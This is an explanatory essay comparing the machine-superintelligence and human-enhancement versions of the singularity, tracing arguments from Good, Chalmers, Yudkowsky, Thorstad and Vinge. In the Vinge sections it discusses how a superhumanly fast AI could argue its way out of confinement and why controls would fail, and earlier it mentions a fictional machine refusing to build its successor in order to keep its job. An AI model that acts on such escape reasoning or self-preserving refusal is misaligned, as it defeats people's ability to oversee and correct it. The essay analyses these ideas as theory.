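# Intelligence explosion: the two rival singularity hypotheses, superintelligent machines and enhanced humans

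## What the two singularity hypotheses claim

A technological singularity is a proposed point or period when accelerating technology causes a break in human history, and people living before it cannot predict what comes after. Some writers expect it to come from machines that design better machines until the most capable minds on Earth are software. Others expect it to come from people who enhance their own brains and bodies until they or their descendants are no longer human in the present sense.

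*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, makes this distinction in its opening overview. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, wrote the overview with the philosophers Eric Steinhart and James Moor and with David Pearce, who contributed one of the essays. They had found that people arguing about "the singularity" disagreed about its causes, its timescale and even whether it was an event or a period, so it was unclear whether they were discussing one coherent idea. Eden and his colleagues therefore put fifteen questions to economists, biologists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, starting with what the claim is and how it could be refuted. The contributors who took a singularity seriously described two very different futures.

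According to the machine hypothesis, the singularity will come from software minds that improve themselves or design better successors. People would build the first program capable of this work, its successor would do the work better, and each generation would take less time to arrive than the last. The statistician I. J. Good named this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Humans would start it without having to change themselves, and after a few generations it might continue without their help.

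The posthuman hypothesis is that the singularity will come from humans who enhance, extend or replace their own brains and bodies. Eden and colleagues describe these posthumans as a race free of aging, disease and the present limits of human thought. Supporters disagree about how much of the body would remain. Pearce, who calls his version a "biointelligence explosion", expects posthumans to keep a biological core, while others expect people to copy their brains into software.

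Both hypotheses depend on superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because it does only one thing. Eden and colleagues suggest that IQ would become a meaningless measure for a superintelligent mind. That seems right, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and can't measure a mind far outside the human range.

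Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improved system does more of the work of making the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary improvement because the system's capacity to improve grows, not just its score on some task. A chess program that learns to play better chess, for example, does not get better at writing chess programs. The same paper describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts a loop as recursive self-improvement even if it only speeds up progress by some multiple or its gains soon taper off, so evidence that the loop exists is not enough to show that it leads to an explosion.

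Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It is partly a moral position, and a person can hold it without expecting a singularity. A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humans whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Intelligence amplification (IA) is the usual name for raising human intellectual performance with tools, networks, implants or biology, as opposed to building a separate machine mind.

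### Acceleration and discontinuity

Eden and colleagues classed an essay as being about a singularity if and only if it described something accelerating and held that the acceleration would lead to a discontinuity, a turning point in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad breaks a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will produce the discontinuity. Different authors choose different quantities, such as the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, the output of the economy, or the spacing between milestones in evolution.

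A large asteroid could suddenly end civilization, but its impact would not be a singularity because no acceleration precedes it. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating, and even that superintelligence will emerge, but his view is not a singularity hypothesis because he argues that on a cosmic scale this step is no more important than earlier jumps in complexity.

The test is still too broad. Eden and colleagues allow the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to years, and they credit Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), with observing both acceleration and discontinuity in the shift from factory work to knowledge work. That was a large social change, but it involved no new kind of mind. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence as a third condition and explained that he and his colleagues had left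 it out of their 2012 definition because they took it to be implied. Faster chips or faster economic growth may satisfy the first condition, but they are only indirect evidence about the third, that superintelligent minds will appear.

Acceleration alone does not produce a discontinuity. A quantity that doubles every two years rises more and more steeply, but its doubling time stays the same, so no date on the curve marks a break.

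### Three meanings of one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". A couple of them require no new minds, such as the point at which technological growth peaks and starts to slow. Three meanings cause most of the confusion: a quantity that goes to infinity, a horizon past which prediction fails, and a turning point in history.

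In mathematics, one meaning of "singularity" is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Some kinds of growth reach such a point in a finite time. Suppose a population doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within a century, and at the end of the century the formula gives no finite number. In a 1960 paper, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to about two thousand years of world population estimates and calculated that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

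That day has now passed, and world population is somewhere above 8 billion. The choice of day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. The curve's projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed. The curve then failed because people chose to have fewer children.

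Sandberg points out that few if any writers believe the rate of progress will literally become infinite, so critics who dismiss the singularity as unphysical on that ground are rejecting a claim that almost nobody makes. He treats an infinity in a growth model as a sign that the model will stop applying before that point. The model can still describe the growth leading up to it quite well. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes the return of von Foerster's shape of curve as a hypothesis about software, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce that produces better AI systems.

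The horizon meaning comes from black holes. An outside observer can see nothing that happens beyond a black hole's boundary, the event horizon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes a 1983 essay in which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, drew the comparison. Once humans create minds that surpass their own, he wrote, history will enter a state as impenetrable to them as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In this sense, the break is in what people can know. If they cannot predict what a much cleverer mind will do, they cannot forecast much beyond the time when such minds start making the important decisions. This meaning doesn't require anything to become infinite, and people living past the horizon may find the world ordinary.

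Taken strictly, this is a problem for both hypotheses, since their supporters often describe life after the singularity in some detail. It is also easily confused with the claim that the change is irreversible, because an event horizon is a point of no return as well as a limit on what can be seen. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon", the natural reading was that there is no going back, which could be true even if the future were easy to foresee.

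In the plainest sense, a singularity is a turning point after which human life follows a different course, whether or not anyone saw it coming. The word entered the subject in roughly this sense. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

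Later writers, including Eden and colleagues, present Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words. Ulam put quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks just before it, but not around this one, and he did not record who chose the word "singularity". The sentence mentions neither intelligent machines nor altered humans, so neither camp can claim it. Eden and colleagues think the word appealed mainly because of its link with black holes. That fits Vinge but fits Ulam less well, because "essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of complex functions for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value without settling on any. As mathematicians talking in the 1950s, Ulam and von Neumann probably had this meaning in mind.

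### Forerunners

The idea that machines will surpass humans is older than the term "singularity". The English writer Samuel Butler argued for it in "Darwin among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863. He based his argument on the new theory of evolution, which he applied to technology. The people in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) reject advanced machinery because they fear it will surpass them. Alan Turing had the novel in mind in 1951, when he said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

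The American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate when human thought would reach its limit. In an essay dated 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he supposed that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the number of years that the previous phase lasted. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gave way to a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would then end in 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would bring thought to its limit in 1921. Eden and colleagues credit Adams with a forecast of about 2025 and remark how close it is to modern ones, but he reached that date only by letting the Mechanical Phase run for another hundred years. A worse problem is that the calculated date is meaningless, because it depends on the unit of time. If the 300 years of the Mechanical Phase are counted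 as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, and the Electric Phase shrinks to five years. Adams still deserves credit for what may be the first picture of history as a curve running off to infinity.

The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose book on the subject came out in 1955, expected accelerating progress to reach a "critical point". He advocated both artificial intelligence and the biological enhancement of humans, before separate camps had formed around the two ideas.

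### Why the two are rivals, and where they mix

The hypotheses differ on what causes the singularity and who lives after it. In the machine hypothesis, humans build a superintelligence that is separate from them and that they may not control, while in the posthuman hypothesis they become superintelligent themselves. Eden sums up the difference as "AI or IA?" (artificial intelligence or intelligence amplification), and Pearce as "Will our successors be our descendants?"

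The two hypotheses are rivals more over timing than over what is possible, since neither rules out the other's route. Eden calls the rivalry a race. Much therefore depends on generation time, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes. New software doesn't need the couple of decades that a human child needs to grow up and join the research.

Eden also presents artificial superintelligence as one of the greatest threats to human existence, and posthuman superintelligence as humanity's most magnificent transcendence. This contrast is a fair description of how people tended to write about the two scenarios, but it is not part of either hypothesis. Eden undercuts it in his own report, where he warns that a superintelligence of either kind could be lethally indifferent to ordinary humans. Someone who declined enhancement, or could not afford it, might have good reason to fear neighbors who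 had accepted it.

Many proposals mix the two hypotheses. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software, is the hardest to classify. Eden and colleagues put it on the posthuman side because the mind began as a human one. Sandberg groups it with AI because both would make mental ability copyable, which he expects to lead to extremely rapid growth. Both classifications are reasonable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil deliberately combines the two hypotheses, expecting humans and machines to merge, and even Pearce's biological humans rely on software to help them rewrite their genes.

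Each hypothesis could also be right about only one of the two questions. Machines might cause the break and then redesign any willing humans. The machine hypothesis would then be right about the cause, and the posthuman hypothesis would be right about some of the survivors. For the same reason, evidence for one hypothesis is not automatically evidence for the other. An AI system that speeds up AI research supports the machine hypothesis, but on its own it is no evidence that anyone can safely redesign a human brain.

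## Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965

The machine hypothesis in its usual form goes back to one short paragraph by I. J. Good. He had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, when the two of them talked about intelligent machines, and he published the paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about the brain. His argument takes up three sentences. With the assumptions it needs written in, it runs as follows:

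1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is a single skill, which the machine has in full (unstated).
4. So the machine can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each better machine can design a better one again (unstated).
6. The improvements do not shrink from one machine to the next (unstated).
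7. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Developing a computer takes circuit design, materials science, programming, manufacturing and testing, and a machine might be far ahead of people in some of these and ordinary in others. Good's definition excludes such a machine because it requires surpassing people at everything, but real machines could surpass people at some skills before others. One could be brilliant at mathematics and still have to wait months for a factory to produce its designs. Good also compares his machine with "any man", a single person, whereas whole industries design computers. A machine that outclassed every individual engineer might still achieve less than the industry.

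Good's argument has a smaller gap in the step where the machine designs one better than itself. A designer better than any human can produce a machine better than humans could produce, but that machine isn't necessarily better than its designer. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by pointing out that if humans designed the first machine, it is one of the machines humans can design, so a machine better than any of those must be better than the first. For the next round, the new machine has to be better at design specifically, not just more intelligent in some other way.

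Good briefly considered whether the process would continue. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This addresses the possibility that a machine would refuse to continue, but not the harder question of whether it would be able to. On that question he offered only a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no reason for the figure of double. He also gave no argument that successive improvements would stay as large, which is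 the subject of most of the later dispute.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop this condition. Chalmers, for example, stops quoting just before it.

### The rest of the paper and Good's other versions

The paper opens with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good said little to support it. He hoped that such machines would solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems the machines themselves would cause. He put the value of one such machine at a megakeynes, a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain".

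Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain recalls things, because Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a word or idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together for up to about half a second. Good assumed that an active assembly also damps down the rest of the cortex. He added subassemblies, which are smaller, more tightly connected groups that stay active after the whole assembly has tired, typically for about ten seconds. On this theory, one idea brings another to mind because their assemblies share subassemblies. The subassemblies that a sentence leaves active also carry its meaning after the listener has forgotten the wording, which saves a lot of storage. If every proposition had a hundred wordings, a brain that linked wordings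 instead of meanings would need 10,000 links for each pair of propositions.

The explosion argument does not depend on this theory, but the theory was part of why Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that handled language well and learned from reward and punishment, as a child does. Neural networks did come to dominate AI, though without the miniature radio transmitters that he thought might connect the neurons. He also considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

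He had first made the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The lecture was mainly about the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposed that a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start designing a better one. At that point an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He expected the transition to be very short, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near some critical size. He therefore valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which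 he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

A third version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), is the most relevant to the rivalry between the two singularity hypotheses. Good guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and he explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened before in any science. He wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought there probably was no ceiling, and that if there was, it might last only until the specially bred geniuses attacked the problem. So Good had a posthuman route in mind three years before his famous paper, as a fallback in case machine intelligence proved limited.

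Good apparently became much gloomier late in life. The evidence is a biographical note he wrote in 1998, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. His former assistant later gave a copy to the filmmaker James Barrat, who quotes from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good recalls his opening sentence about the survival of man and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat calls this a U-turn, which fits the sentence about survival better than Good's thinking as a whole, since he had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes in 1958. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that he had come to doubt the explosion itself.

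### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
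2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest in it.

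He gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers replaces Good's guess about double the cost with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, in Chalmers's example, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since people can nearly always improve a working program or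 learning algorithm. This is a good argument for some improvement beyond the human level, and Chalmers needs only a small improvement at this stage.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever or whatever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and each exceeds its creator by at least δ. Enough steps of that size add up to AI++. The sequence depends on the *proportionality thesis*, which Good needed but never stated. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

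Chalmers makes the thesis more plausible by weakening it. It has to hold only for one class of systems that people can build, and only for perhaps a hundred steps. It can also be about an ability other than intelligence. If better programmers write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. This version is also the best available repair for the assumption that design is a single skill, but it predicts an explosion in science, persuasion or weapon design only if those abilities rise with programming. Chalmers grants that this is a separate question for each of them.

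He also thinks enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion by finding further enhancements that ordinary people would miss. But he suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage", because biology limits the speed of thought and perhaps its architecture.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers printed in his 2012 response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording is Good's with the subject changed, but hardly anyone would accept the conclusion. Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis probably fails for teaching. A teacher who is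 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits them all anyway. The parody does not refute Good, but it shows that the form of his argument proves nothing without separate evidence that the proportionality thesis holds for machines.

### Gains that run away and gains that level off

In a numerical version of one of Chalmers's illustrations of how the thesis might fail, the first designer scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that is 10 percent better. In the first case, every later machine also improves on its maker by 10 percent. In the second, each gain is half the one before, so 10 percent is followed by 5 and then 2.5. In the third, the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 10 percent.

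| Round | Gain always 10% | Gain halves each round | Gain is 10% divided by the round number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110.0 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 116 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 119 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 125 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 156 |

If each machine improves on its maker by the same ratio, the machines pass 100 times the starting score in round 49. If the gain halves each round, they never get more than about 21 percent above the starting score, even though every machine is better than its maker. The first round is the same in both cases, so observing it alone would not show which one is happening.

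The third case has no ceiling, so in principle it satisfies Good's claim that each machine can design a better one. But it takes more than 600 rounds to double the starting score. For endless improvement to become an explosion, the gains must be large enough and the rounds short enough, since 49 rounds could take a week or a thousand years.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the same point against Chalmers, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this, because each machine must exceed its maker by at least δ. That is correct, but as he acknowledged, the objection then applies to the premise that such a machine will always follow.

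### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restates the question in economic terms, as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses the results of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asks whether each unit of thought invested this way returns more or less than one unit.

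Yudkowsky compares this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to by causing fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that came later, from the slow decay of fission products, a pile with the same *k* would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. The example does show that a small change in the return can make the difference between a reaction that dies away and a disaster, and that the delay before each return matters as much as its size.

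He sets out three cases. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that *w* units of work return only log(*w*) units, because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that invests 1,000 units then gets back about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If it adds those to its investment, the return rises to about 6.91 and practically stops there.

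If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves like this, since clever people reinvest their discoveries and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AI systems would raise the growth rate gradually as they took over more of the work, and no single system would matter much compared with billions of people. This case addresses a gap in Good's argument, which compares a machine with a single man rather than with all of humanity.

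An intelligence explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and returns that arrive quickly. The AI would have to gain a lot by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that returns could be this high. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently did not become exponentially harder. People have made all their discoveries since then without being able to use the results to enlarge or speed up their own brains, which an AI could do with its hardware and software.

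He himself calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence against the fizzle, but it covers only the change from ape to human, and the dispute is about what comes after.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes a stronger claim than Good's. Thorstad argues against the claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until it is several orders of magnitude above the human level. Good claimed only that machines would leave people far behind, and that they would do so faster than any earlier science had advanced. Some of Thorstad's objections weaken Good's claim much less than the one he attacks.

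He argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the rest take more effort. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. In chip research, the effort required to double capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He says replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

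The chip figures are less damaging than they look. If capacity doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took only about 14 percent more effort than the last. Firms supplied the extra effort by hiring people, but an AI loop would have to supply it from its own gains. It would have kept up if doubling the computing capacity produced even 20 percent more useful research. A loop whose returns fell as fast as the drug industry's would have much more trouble. Thorstad is right that returns per unit of effort will fall, but the outcome depends on how fast they fall for AI research and how fast the effort grows, and no one yet knows either rate.

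His next objection is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the work can go arbitrarily fast and the other tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole job becomes at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky's answer is that a rational agent looks for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers, had gone through possible limiting factors in their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 essay collection. They considered seven:

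- the rate of economic growth and the supply of investment
- the slowness of experiments
- the complexity of software
- hardware requirements
- bandwidth
- the time that light takes to cross a large machine
- the possibility that human-level intelligence needs quantum computing or something stranger

They concluded that probably none of these would prevent machines from reaching a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Slow experiments seem the most serious item on the list. They replied that some experiments are slow only because nobody has thought of a quicker one, and that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from many small tests. That is plausible for some experiments, but they admitted that nobody can say in advance how many. Such a bottleneck limits the speed of the process more than its end point. If AI research could speed up only tenfold, it would still do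 a decade's work in a year, which might well be explosive in Good's sense. The list doesn't include ideas becoming harder to find.

Physical limits are the weakest objection to the claim that machines will far surpass people. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that physics rules out infinite growth, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits, and nobody in this exchange gives a reason to think that they are. Thorstad's better point is that growth slows while engineers look for ways around a limit, which counts against a very fast explosion.

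Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. But whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. Only the scale that tracks the ability to design better AI matters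 for the loop, and neither side has shown which scale that is.

There is very little positive evidence for sustained growth. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one comparison, saying that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also not obvious that the difference in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines had any design ability to pass on. These criticisms seem right. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that he had no knockdown argument for AI++, that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. Researchers can now measure how much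 AI systems speed up AI research, which is far better evidence than the Turing comparison. But a speed-up over two or three generations would still not show whether later gains would hold steady or halve.

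## Vinge's singularity, 1993

Good considered breeding clever humans as a fallback in case machines proved limited, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated both enhanced humans and machines as serious routes to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He defined the singularity by the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whatever its source, so he did not have to choose between the two hypotheses.

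Vinge's idea of the singularity began with machines. In an interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, which compared the singularity with a black hole, was about intelligences that people would "create". He also wrote that a novelist setting a realistic story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

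Ten years later he listed four routes:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Awake computers belong to the machine hypothesis, while interfaces and biology belong to the posthuman hypothesis. Networks do not fit neatly into either, because ordinary people would be parts of the superhuman mind. Vinge saw the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence. That reason is weaker because the routes are not all independent. He said that computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would set back all three.

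Vinge also based his dates on hardware. He extrapolated from the steady improvement of computers and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He had no comparable trend for biology, so his dates don't indicate when biologists might succeed.

### Why progress would speed up

Vinge compared human foresight with natural selection. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new trait in the world itself, by whether the animals that have it survive and breed. People can simulate what would happen and drop most bad ideas without trying them, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from people as people are from other animals. They would also use that speed to create still more intelligent minds in less and less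 time, as in Good's explosion.

The argument applies to enhanced humans as well as machines, since it requires only a mind with faster foresight. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the knowledge that goes into it, so slow experiments would limit progress here too. Also, human foresight was a new method, while faster foresight only speeds it up. So the comparison supports a large acceleration, though not necessarily one as large as the step from animals to people.

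Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after it began. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on Slammer, a computer worm that spread around the world in minutes in 2003. Slammer is weak evidence for this because the speed at which copies of a finished program spread doesn't indicate how fast anyone can invent a better one.

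### Why prediction would fail

Vinge thought people would be unable to see past the singularity because the important new ideas would no longer come from them. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology will do, had felt this first. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the future". In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired, he said he was making the "very narrow" claim that things would be "completely unknowable" once machines smarter than humans arrived.

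Calling the world after the singularity "completely unknowable" is too strong, and Vinge did not hold to that view consistently. In his 1993 paper, he described superhuman minds that communicate at very high bandwidth and can copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also predicted that minds of about human ability would still have uses, perhaps in jobs as lowly as signal processing. In 2005 he said only that what came afterward would be "less knowable" than the results of earlier advances. Two years later he made a stronger claim again, that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

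The milder version is much easier to defend. A beginner playing a chess master can't predict the moves but can predict who will win, and a superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics. Unlike flatworms, people can also reason abstractly about minds different from their own. They would still be unable to predict most of the details, which would make planning difficult.

The posthuman routes complicate the claim, because how far ahead people can see depends on their intelligence. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) observed that many enthusiasts found intelligence amplification comforting for this reason. A person who became smarter as events unfolded might find the singularity as easy to follow as past technological revolutions, but someone whose intelligence stayed the same would not.

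### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge gave the name "weak superhumanity" to a mind that is like a human one but runs much faster. He used the idea to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He imagined a prisoner in a house whose masters think a million times more slowly, so that five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for them. Over a period of years, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

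"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the kind of thinking as well as its speed. Vinge asked his audience to imagine running a dog's mind very fast, then asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no, because a fast dog would still have no language or algebra. Vinge allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

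Vinge's argument from faster simulation requires only weak superhumanity, but his claim about prediction requires the strong kind, since people could often make sense of a fast human-like mind if they had time to study its work. He gave no separate argument that the weak kind would lead to the strong, which leaves a gap in his case. It might, because fast minds could put thousands of years of thought into the problem, but the dog example suggests that extra time may not be enough.

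Unlike dogs, humans can make major discoveries without any change in the basic design of their brains. They discovered both calculus and the germ theory of disease within the last thousand years. Weak superhumanity could therefore transform the world even if strong superhumanity never arrived.

Vinge thought enhanced humans would end up in the strong category too. He argued that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because one of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He doubted that the eventual mind would have much fellow feeling for the person it had once been. In his account, even the most benign form of human enhancement leads to beings that people today would find deeply strange.

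### Why competition would make it unavoidable

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would remain true even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

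Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines or build rules into them, then use the results safely. Vinge used his example of the prisoner to argue against confinement. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, and that competitors would choose the more capable machine.

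This is in tension with Vinge's criticism of Good, who he said had overlooked that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever built it first would not control it, and a government that believed this would have little reason to race. Vinge's best defense is that rivals compete in small steps, each of which gives its owner a real advantage, and nobody knows which step will be the last safe one. He expected even the researchers to be surprised, having thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

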